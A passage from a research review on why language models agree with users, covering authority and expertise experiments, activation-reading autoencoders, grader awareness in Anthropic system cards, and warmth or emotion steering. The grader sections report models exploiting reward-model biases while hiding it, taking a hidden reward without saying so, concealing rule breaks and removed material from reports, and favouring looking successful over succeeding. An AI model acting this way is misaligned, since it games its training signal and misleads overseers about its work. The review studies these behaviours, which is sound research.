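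A simpler explanation is that the vectors for single questions may work mainly because they contain the physician's answer. If a physician's opinion changes the model's answer from C to B on one question and from A to D on the next, each vector contains a change of letter, and averaging cancels these changes out. This could also explain why the writing-style vector worked even though it was an average. Mammen and colleagues built it from correct answers, and it was most effective in the middle layers, where the models may not yet have selected a letter.

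### Why the experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues had the user claim expertise, while Mammen and Joswin and their colleagues described a third party. An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters, because they also tried third-party versions of their prompts. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the wrong opinion:

| Model | User, beginner | User, advanced | Third party, beginner | Third party, advanced |
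|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

The first four models were trained to follow instructions, and all four agreed more with an advanced third party than with a beginner, by 5.9 to 11.4 points. The other three show no consistent pattern. Even in Llama, agreement didn't rise steadily with expertise, since an intermediate third party (37.6%) was slightly more persuasive than an advanced one. But a model that didn't represent standing at all probably couldn't produce these differences. The appendix therefore contradicts the conclusion that models don't encode authority.

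Joswin and colleagues suggest that models discount what users say about themselves because anyone can claim to be an expert. This would explain why a user's claimed expertise made so little difference, but not why the models agreed with users so much. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was 13.6 points higher, on average, when an opinion came from the user rather than a third party. Llama agreed with a self-described beginner more often than with an expert third party, so most of its agreement with users must come from something other than their standing.

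Newer models can show the opposite order. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the source raised the rate of wrong answers by 79.3 points and the user raised it by 20.8. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the source raised it by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. Neither had much effect on Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. Kumar and Chopra note that developers increasingly train models not to defer to users, which may explain part of the change. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a verified answer is better evidence than a user's confident opinion.

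A user's claimed expertise does affect models' answers in some experiments. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) let seven models answer a question and then had a user suggest a different answer. The models were generally more likely to switch when the user seemed more expert. Most of these models were newer than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, and the six whose size is public were all larger. The user also spoke after the model had answered, so size, training and timing could each have contributed to the difference in results.

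The choice of models can't explain the whole conflict, because Llama-3.1-8B gave very different results in two similar tests. In Mammen and colleagues' MedQA test, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points, but it had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 31.3% without an endorsement. In Joswin and colleagues' test, which used the same kind of questions and nearly identical endorsements, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy to 15%. The way the researchers asked for an answer probably matters here as much as the model does.

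The prompts also differ in order. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Mammen and Joswin and their colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Order affects how much a model agrees overall, but it can't be the reason that standing seemed not to matter, because standing did matter in Wang and colleagues' third-party prompts, which also put the opinion first.

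Joswin and colleagues also complain that phrases in the descriptions, such as being able to work independently on common tasks, convey skill but no institutional rank. This complaint is fair, and some of the roles, such as "a Capable in Econometrics", are barely grammatical. Joswin and colleagues also say that the descriptions were often about the wrong field, so that a junior in machine learning might comment on high-school biology. This is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues say they inserted "the MMLU subject" into each description, which could mean the subject of the question itself.

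The descriptions may also have sounded too much alike. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) varied a user's stated credentials separately from the sophistication of the user's language. They tested open models on TruthfulQA questions in English and in regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. In some models, sophisticated language produced more deference than stated credentials did. Deference also differed between regional varieties of the same language, so models may have picked up local conventions about who sounds authoritative.

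If models judge people partly by how they write, Wang and colleagues' test was bound to find little, because its beginners and experts all write in the same polished style and differ only in the expertise they claim. The novice in statistics, for example, has "just started exploring this topic" and is "gaining initial understanding".

### What overlapping clusters can show

Even without the third-party results, the overlap in the PCA plot would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't register standing. PCA keeps the largest differences, and the largest difference among these prompts is whether they describe the user at all. PCA also normally places the average of all the points at zero, so the prompts without a description fall on one side and those for all three levels of expertise fall together on the other.

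A small example shows what this does to cosines. Suppose the averages after PCA are (−9, 0) with no description, (3, 0.5) for beginners, (3, 0) for intermediate users and (3, −0.5) for advanced users. The second number separates the three levels perfectly. Yet the cosine between beginners and advanced users is

(3 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (3² + 0.5²) = 8.75 / 9.25 ≈ 0.95

and the cosine between beginners and prompts with no description is about −0.99. Wang and colleagues' figures look much like this. Their beginners and advanced users were, if anything, a little further apart, at 0.903, and the cosine fell as the gap in expertise grew. They also looked only at the last layer, where a model may no longer keep information that it used earlier.

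Joswin and colleagues also used PCA but got a different result. For each question, they subtracted the activation without an endorsement, and they compared only prompts that had an endorser. The physician was clearly separated from the resident and the two students, who clustered together. In Gemma, the cosine between the average shifts for the physician and the first-year student was only 0.57. This suggests that models register something closer to whether the endorser is fully qualified than to four distinct ranks. DeepSeek-R1's losses fit this interpretation, since most of the increase comes between the resident and the physician.

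Two directions can have a high cosine and still affect behaviour differently. Kumar and Chopra subtracted average activations to find one direction for a source's endorsement and another for a user's. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.90 to 0.995 across the models they tested. In GPT-OSS-20B, where it was 0.995 (an angle of less than six degrees), removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 77.5 points and slightly increased agreement with the user. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 16.1 points and agreement with the source by 9.4.

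It is surprising that directions so close together have such different effects, and Kumar and Chopra say they haven't isolated the component responsible. They got a consistent result from a second method. They took the difference between source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and added the remainder at the part of the prompt that names the speaker. In three models, pushing from source toward user closed 55–61% of the gap between agreement with a source and agreement with a user, without changing the prompt's text.

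*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a more direct search for standing. The researchers wrote sentences in which users present themselves as experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others in which they present themselves as novices. Subtracting the average activations gave a vector e. They then scored any new context by how far its last activation h extends along that vector:

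E = |h · e| / ‖e‖

They report steering experiments as evidence that this direction affects the model's estimate of the user's competence. These sentences are users' claims about themselves, the kind of claim that Wang and colleagues believe models fail to encode.

### When following an expert is good reasoning

Mammen and Joswin and their colleagues both call deference to experts a bias. But experts are right more often than other people, and a model that ignored this would be throwing away evidence. Suppose a question has four options. A model gives probability p_A to its own answer, A, and p_B to an expert's answer, B. The expert is right with probability r, and when wrong is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The odds of B against A should then be

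(p_B × r) : (p_A × (1 − r) / 3)

Suppose the model starts with 70% on A and 10% on each other option. If a physician who is right 90% of the time says B, the odds of B against A are 0.09 to 0.023, or nearly four to one, and the model should switch. If a student who is right 40% of the time says B, the odds are 0.04 to 0.14, and the model should keep its answer. So a rational model would also follow the physician and ignore the student. If it had started 99% sure of A, it should have kept A even when the physician said B.

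Mammen and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether deference pays. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.381 in accuracy from a physician who was right and lost 0.356 from one who was wrong. If the physician is right on a share q of the questions, the gains and losses balance when

0.381 × q = 0.356 × (1 − q), so q ≈ 0.48

A physician who is right more than 48% of the time therefore improves the model's accuracy, assuming the physician's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions. The threshold is 57% for Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model that scored higher without help. A real board-certified physician should score well above both thresholds on a medical exam. The endorsed answer was always wrong in Wang and Joswin and their colleagues' experiments, so those experiments could measure how much deference lowers accuracy but not how much it raises it.

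The calculation also implies that a model should defer more when it is less sure, and Guo and colleagues tested this. They asked each model the same question up to 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. The researchers then had a user suggest a new option, which was always wrong. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0, and 37.6% of the time when H was above 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. The same pattern held on average for business and medical questions, with smaller differences.

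Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 pure sycophancy, because the model changes its answer despite being certain. This happened 29.0% of the time on their medical diagnosis questions. But a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times in a row, and the researchers did not separate cases where its first answer was right from cases where it was wrong. On difficult medical questions, even consistent answers may be wrong quite often, in which case the model would have some reason to defer to a user who seems to be a doctor. To show that a model defers too much, an experimenter would need to know how often its consistent answers are correct and how often the person contradicting it is right.

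## The case that models represent a grader that rewards and punishes

Unlike a professor or a physician, a grader influences a model's answers even when the prompt doesn't mention it, because its scores shaped the model in training. On one view, the audience a model represents most clearly is therefore whatever scores it.

On this view, language models have representations of a grader that are active even during tasks that never mention one, and a model's behaviour depends on what it represents the grader as rewarding. This is a stronger claim than that models have some representation of graders, which is true of any model trained on text about machine learning. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and most of that evidence relies on a new tool that turns activations into English.

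### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only what its makers decided to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that doesn't need a property chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

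1. The verbalizer receives a single activation, h, from a fixed layer in the middle or later part of the network. The researchers insert h into a prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short snippets, z, describing it.
2. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces an activation of its own, AR(z).
3. Training adjusts both models to bring AR(z) closer to h.

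The quantity they try to reduce is the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to h.

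Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

They report success as the share of variance explained:

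share explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The share explained is then 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full training brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A few hundred words can therefore capture most of what distinguishes one activation from another, but they leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

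### Invented details

The reconstruction error doesn't penalise false statements. If a false sentence helps the reconstructor get close to h, training will strengthen it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the explanations claimed about the text the model was reading and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

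Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the explanations for recurring themes. But they could check only claims about the text. If an explanation includes a claim that the model is worried about its grade, there is nothing to compare that claim with.

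The method might also favour that kind of explanation. The prompt for the initial summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be thinking about" as it read, and the researchers admit that this wording is leading. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so when given an activation that represents only a long and fussy coding task, it might guess that there is a grader, because such tasks usually have one, and write that down.

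One experiment comes close to a test with a known answer. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score chatbots, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out what was wrong with the model.

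Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything.

This is good evidence that the tool can reveal a representation of a scorer when a model has one. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the fictional study and may have drawn the story from its own training. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. This is evidence against that explanation, because a verbalizer that only repeated what it had learned should have mentioned reward models at both layers.

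### Changing a reward into a penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether information about a sanction affects what a model does. They used a toy problem from Nitishinskaya and Schoen in which a user asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The system prompt, where developers normally put instructions, contains one line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one.

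Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Even answers became more common as the reward increased. The autoencoder's explanations referred to the reward for even numbers, a suspected test of the model's alignment, and an unsettled choice between odd and even answers.

The researchers then intervened at a single token, the bracket that closes the tag around the reward rule, where the explanations mentioned the reward most strongly:

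1. They had the verbalizer describe the activation at that token.
2. They edited the description so that rewards became penalties. "Even is rewarded", for instance, became "even is penalized".
3. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, v = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).
4. They repeated this for five descriptions and averaged the results.
5. They added the average to the model's activation at that token only, and let the model answer.

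They ran the whole procedure ten times with fresh descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The model still answered with a number every time, so the vector hadn't simply disrupted its output.

In the reward experiment, the edit replaced only the words about reward, yet it changed which numbers the model chose. This suggests that the vector altered something the model uses to decide between odd and even. A similar edit in the researchers' test on rhyming verse is less informative. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, and the model often ended its line with "mouse", but the vector might just have made that word more likely.

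This result doesn't show that the edit made the model represent a penalty, because Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers whenever there is no reward for even ones. A vector that only removed the information about the reward would have the same effect. A better test would offer a reward for odd numbers, ask for an odd number, and make the same edit. If the edit makes the model represent a penalty, the model should start giving even numbers. If it only removes the information about the reward, the model should keep giving odd ones.

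The experiment also doesn't separate sanction from directive authority. The reward rule was in the system prompt, so the model may have read it as a hint about what the developer wanted, in which case the edit changed an apparent instruction. A follow-up experiment could separate the two with a system prompt stating that the developer wants odd numbers but a faulty scoring program rewards even ones.

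Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the behaviour is brittle. Whether Opus 4.6 answers with an odd or an even number depends on small details of the prompt and even on numerical details of the computation, and they could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is best read as showing that information about a reward can affect an answer without appearing in the model's text, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

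### How often graders appear in training

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Several of Anthropic's cards cover grader awareness during training, when there really is a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls unspoken grader awareness rare and gives two examples but no overall rate. In one, the model broke a restriction in its instructions and made its work look compliant. In the other, it removed material that its instructions protected and didn't mention the removal in its report.

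In both examples, the explanations mentioned grading but the model's text did not. In the second, they referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and some described worry that the model would lose marks for the removal. The system prompt in that example described how the model would earn its reward, so it is unsurprising that the model represented a grader somewhere. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

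To check the explanations, Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into parts from a fixed list of learned concepts. Anthropic found a concept related to knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. It suspects that the list was too short to include one, and it trusts the explanations because they mentioned grading at so many tokens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that around 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes showed signs of the model reasoning about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes and had the verbalizer describe the activations at fifty random tokens from the model's side of each. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. A second classifier judged 0.5% of all episodes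 to be exploitative, meaning that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. That figure includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, and Anthropic thinks many of them may be fairly harmless.

Anthropic believes that 5% could be too low, since fifty tokens are a small part of an episode. It could also be too high. Suppose that one positive description is enough to flag an episode, as it was when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, and that the verbalizer and classifier together see a nonexistent grader once in every thousand descriptions. The share of episodes that they would flag by mistake is

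1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Anthropic says that earlier experiments give it some confidence that the verbalizer isn't inventing the awareness, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

Opus 4.8's written reasoning is evidence that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote about what "the grader" would probably check, although nobody had told it that the task was graded. Most of these tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, with hints that no ordinary user was present, such as a bare machine with one usable application or unusually wordy instructions. Anthropic found this reasoning concerning because it implied that the model was prioritizing looking successful over actually succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear cases of it in the final model.

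### Passive and exploitative awareness

The most detailed study is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It tested a version of Mythos 5 that differs from the final one, on coding tasks. Anthropic distinguishes passive awareness, where the explanations only note that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, where they describe the model considering how its actions will look to the grader. Most of the awareness was passive, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text.

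Anthropic divided the coding tasks into two groups, one with a higher risk that a model would exploit its grader and one with a lower risk. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. The rates in Anthropic's charts can't be compared with the 5% for Opus 4.8, because that figure covers every kind of training episode and counts only awareness that was both unprompted and unspoken.

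The difference between tasks makes the explanations harder to dismiss as inventions, because a verbalizer that made up graders at random should do so about equally often in both groups. Awareness of the grader also increased during training, mainly in the high-risk tasks. A separate monitor, which checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions, flagged far fewer episodes but showed the same increase. This is roughly what one would expect if training teaches a model about its grader wherever that knowledge helps raise the score.

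Anthropic also checked the explanations with simple probes. It subtracted the activation for "The Assistant is writing code:" from the activations for longer versions of the sentence, which added that the code was part of training and that someone or something would grade it. It then measured how closely activations from real episodes matched the resulting directions. The match was closer in the high-risk tasks and, within those tasks, in episodes where the explanations mentioned a grader.

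The second comparison is more convincing, because the two groups of tasks differ in many ways besides their graders. Subtracting activations doesn't involve a language model that could invent an explanation. A sparse autoencoder again failed to detect any grader awareness, but the probes and explanations agree, so the activations probably do contain information about grading. The probes are weaker evidence for the exploitative kind of grader awareness, because an activation in the "graded by a language model" direction may show only that the model has recognised the type of task.

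### From noticing a grader to serving it

Anthropic cautions that an explanation alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. A model could therefore represent a grader without trying to please it.

To find out whether grader awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from it on high-risk coding tasks. It used three vectors, built from sentences about graded or exploitative coding, and kept the strength low enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. It counted three habits in the way the model presented its work to users:

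- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common. The model's reward for its behaviour also fell, and it fell most with the vector that most specifically described exploiting a judge. As a control, Anthropic built another vector from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

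So the model was serving its grader to some extent, and the representation helped it do so. The three habits look a good deal like accountability, since an employee might do the same things when writing a report for a manager. But Anthropic observed that steering changed how the work was presented more than the content of the solutions, though it didn't measure this.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. If that awareness were the main cause of the habits, it should have fallen further. This suggests that something else about the original prompts also encouraged them.

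A model that attends more to graders doesn't necessarily behave worse, either. Anthropic asked models to summarise coding work that had partly failed. Opus 4.8 had shown signs of reasoning about graders during training, but it left out important problems only 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Much may depend on what the model expects the judge to want. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, but they show how an expected judge could make a model more scrupulous.

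In its more recent measurements, Anthropic tries to count only evaluation awareness that affects what the model does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 counts a transcript as evaluation-aware only if a judge model connects the internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice. This standard covers awareness of tests rather than of graders, and cheema objects that Anthropic still doesn't report in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. A comparable standard for grader awareness would be useful if someone confirmed the connections by steering, because a judge model that reads explanations can accept one that is plausible but wrong.

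None of these experiments involves a user who states a wrong opinion, so they don't directly explain sycophancy. Anthropic found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for real coding work. If ordinary conversations are similar, an active representation of a grader is unlikely to be what made the chatbot give way about the dinosaurs. Graders could still be indirectly responsible. If raters rewarded agreement during training, the model may have learned a habit of agreeing that now operates without any representation of them. Steering against grader awareness in ordinary conversations would help distinguish these possibilities, as would experiments that give a model new beliefs about what its grader rewards. If users' opinions carried just as much weight after such steering, the grader's influence would come from past training rather than from an active representation.

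## The case that warmth and role, not approval-seeking, drive agreement

People sometimes praise a friend's bad idea without wanting anything in return, because they are fond of the friend or think friends should be encouraging. On one view, chatbots agree too readily for similar reasons. Training has given them a warm manner and the role of a helpful assistant, and warm, helpful characters in human writing often avoid contradicting people. Such a model would be sycophantic even if it did not internally represent a judge whose approval was at stake.

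### Emotion vectors in Claude

Much of this case starts from Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the model's activations for 171 emotions. The method has four steps, according to van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who repeated it in two small open models:

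1. A language model writes short stories in which a character feels a certain emotion, without naming the emotion.
2. The researchers run the model under study on these stories and average its activations over every token and story for that emotion.
3. They do the same with neutral stories and find the directions along which those activations vary most.
4. They project these directions out of each emotion's average, to remove what the model represents about stories in general.

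That leaves an emotion vector. The 171 emotion vectors in Claude differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is. Their order along the main direction of difference correlated with people's ratings of the emotion words at r = 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at the best layers of their two models, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude.

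Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with these vectors. Steering it toward emotions such as loving, happy and calm made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. This fits the view that warmth drives agreement, but it doesn't rule out approval-seeking. Happy and loving characters often try to please each other, so the vectors for those emotions might also represent approval-seeking.

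### Separating happiness from approval-seeking

Das tested this possibility in *The Geometry of Yes* (2026), using Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Each emotion vector came from 600 stories. Das averaged the vectors for happy, loving and proud to get a direction for positive emotion, and the vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing to get a direction for approval. Das then projected each direction out of the other and steered the models with both the original directions and the remainders.

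The added vectors were large. At the greatest strength Das used in Qwen, 0.5, the vector was half as long as a typical activation. Gemma stayed stable only up to a strength of 0.2.

The test prompts came in five kinds, with 20 of each: delusions, bad business ideas, beliefs that the world is unreal, questions about whether code was correct, and pseudoscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply validated a false or doubtful claim, and separately whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh. The rates of sycophantic replies were roughly as follows:

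| Steering toward | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 17% |
| Approval | 80% | 62% |
| Approval, with positive emotion removed | 18% | below 17% |
| Positive emotion, with approval removed | above 20% | above 17% |

The approval direction lost its effect after Das removed positive emotion from it. If a wish for approval caused the agreement, some of that effect should have remained, and Das concludes that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy. Das also tried a second round with Qwen in which the user accused the model of being dismissive and repeated the claim without new evidence. Qwen was more sycophantic in this setting even without steering, but the three directions had similar effects.

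A warm tone isn't enough to cause agreement. When Das steered toward approval with positive emotion removed, the replies stayed warm but did not become more sycophantic. Something in happiness, love or pride beyond a friendly manner seems to be the cause, but Das doesn't claim to know what it is.

### What the projection removes

Qwen's drop from 20% to 18% is too small to show that the approval remainder reduces sycophancy. The difference is two replies out of 100, and if Qwen answered each prompt once, the standard error on each rate would be about four points. A safer reading is that the remainder had little effect in Qwen, which is still informative because the full approval direction had a strong effect.

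A harder question is what the remainder represents. Das reports a similarity of 0.74 between the approval vectors and positive valence in Qwen. Suppose that this is the cosine between the two directions. They can then be written with two numbers, one for positive emotion and one for whatever else approval-seeking involves:

positive emotion = (1, 0)

approval = (0.74, 0.67)

Projecting positive emotion out of approval leaves (0, 0.67), which Das's method rescales to (0, 1). The projection discards 0.74² ≈ 55% of the squared length of the approval direction. We can't tell from this calculation whether the discarded part belongs to happiness or to approval-seeking.

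Projecting warmth out of an approval-seeking direction may well remove part of approval-seeking itself. People who want to be liked smile, give compliments and show enthusiasm, and it is hard to imagine approval-seeking without these. What remains after projection may be mostly what distinguishes such people from those who are simply happy, such as neediness or self-doubt. There is no particular reason to expect a model steered toward self-doubt to praise a bad business plan. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found a dominant direction shared by warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding characters, and projection removes this kind of overlap.

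The last row of the table adds less evidence than it seems to. Removing approval from positive emotion gives

(1, 0) − 0.74 × (0.74, 0.67) ≈ (0.45, −0.50)

or (0.67, −0.74) after rescaling. The second number is negative, so this direction points away from the approval remainder. Suppose that steering effects simply add up, with one unit of positive emotion changing the sycophancy rate by a and one unit of the approval remainder changing it by b. The effects are then:

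- approval: 0.74a + 0.67b
- approval, with positive emotion removed: b
- positive emotion, with approval removed: 0.67a − 0.74b

Das found that the approval direction raised sycophancy and that its remainder lowered it. So b is negative, and a and the last expression must both be positive. Effects don't add this neatly in real models, but the other two results already roughly imply the one for positive emotion.

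A better test would hold the characters' manner constant. In one set of stories, a cheerful shop assistant would praise a customer's coat to be liked. In the other, the same assistant would use the same words because the coat suits the customer. The difference between the two sets' average activations would represent the motive with much less of the cheerfulness. If steering along this difference raised sycophancy, Das's conclusion would be wrong.

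### Other explanations of the steering results

Emotion vectors come from stories about characters, so it isn't clear whose feelings they represent in a conversation. A vector for validation-seeking might make the model play an insecure assistant. It might also make the model treat the user as someone who needs validation, which would be another reason to agree.

Positive emotion doesn't increase agreement in every test. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward pleasant or unpleasant emotion while it answered multiple-choice questions on which the user had stated an opinion. On political questions, steering toward unpleasant emotion cut agreement from 78% to 47%, as the warmth account predicts. But on questions about language technology, where agreement started at 97%, steering toward unpleasant emotion cut it to 91% and steering toward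 pleasant emotion cut it to 85%.

Arousal, meaning how excited or calm an emotion is, had a steadier effect. On the political questions, agreement fell to 61% when Sun and colleagues made the model calmer and rose to 84% when they made it more excited. Some of the effect of happiness might therefore come from excitement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in Claude the vector for calm also increased sycophancy.

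Sun and colleagues suggest that emotion vectors act partly through individual words. Words such as "Yes" and "Here" lie closer to pleasant, excited emotions than "can't" and "sorry" do, so steering toward those emotions makes a compliant reply more likely. Their evidence comes from refusals of harmful requests. When they froze the model's scores for 21 telltale words at their starting values, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. Steering a model toward happiness might similarly make it begin with "Great idea!" and then write a reply that fits this opening. But this explanation works less well for their own sycophancy results, which come from multiple-choice questions answered with a letter.

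Das's judge is another possible source of error because it might mistake warmth for agreement. In one example from *FIGS* (2026), a recruiter had told a candidate he was a "shoo-in" before there was a written offer. The reply sympathised with the recruiter but said the comment had caused real harm and advised admitting the mistake to the candidate. An automated scorer flagged this reply as sycophantic, but the judge used in *FIGS* did not. Mistaking warmth for agreement can't alone explain the ratings from Das's judge, since it didn't rate the warm replies produced by the approval remainder as more sycophantic. Human ratings of a sample of replies would show how often the judge was wrong.

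### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models instead of steering them. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Nobody rated the models' answers during this training, so it didn't reward the models for winning approval.

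The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 6.8 points when the question contained neither a wrong belief nor an emotional remark, 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user also added an emotional remark. More than half of the extra errors therefore occur even when the user offers no opinion to agree with, and the user's belief adds only about four points.

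The warm models did worst when users sounded sad, with a gap of 11.9 points even if the user had stated no belief. The gap was only 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. This looks more like comforting people than seeking their approval, though approval-seeking might also be stronger with someone who was upset.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations did not in itself make models much less accurate.

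Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows how often each model chose an answer other than the user's on a sycophancy test, and how often it was right on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

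| Model | Measure | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resisted the user | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| | Right on TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | Resisted the user | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| | Right on TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Resisted the user | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| | Right on TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short test questions. When they trained the models on warm replies to questions more like the test questions, Llama and Qwen3 resisted the user exactly as often as before, and DeepSeek-R1 slightly more often. So a warm style doesn't always increase agreement.

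Their sycophancy results are weak evidence, though, because the models already agreed with the user almost every time and had little room to get worse. The TruthfulQA results are more convincing, but they come from small models. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold control on larger ones, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge, so further training of any kind may harm small models more.

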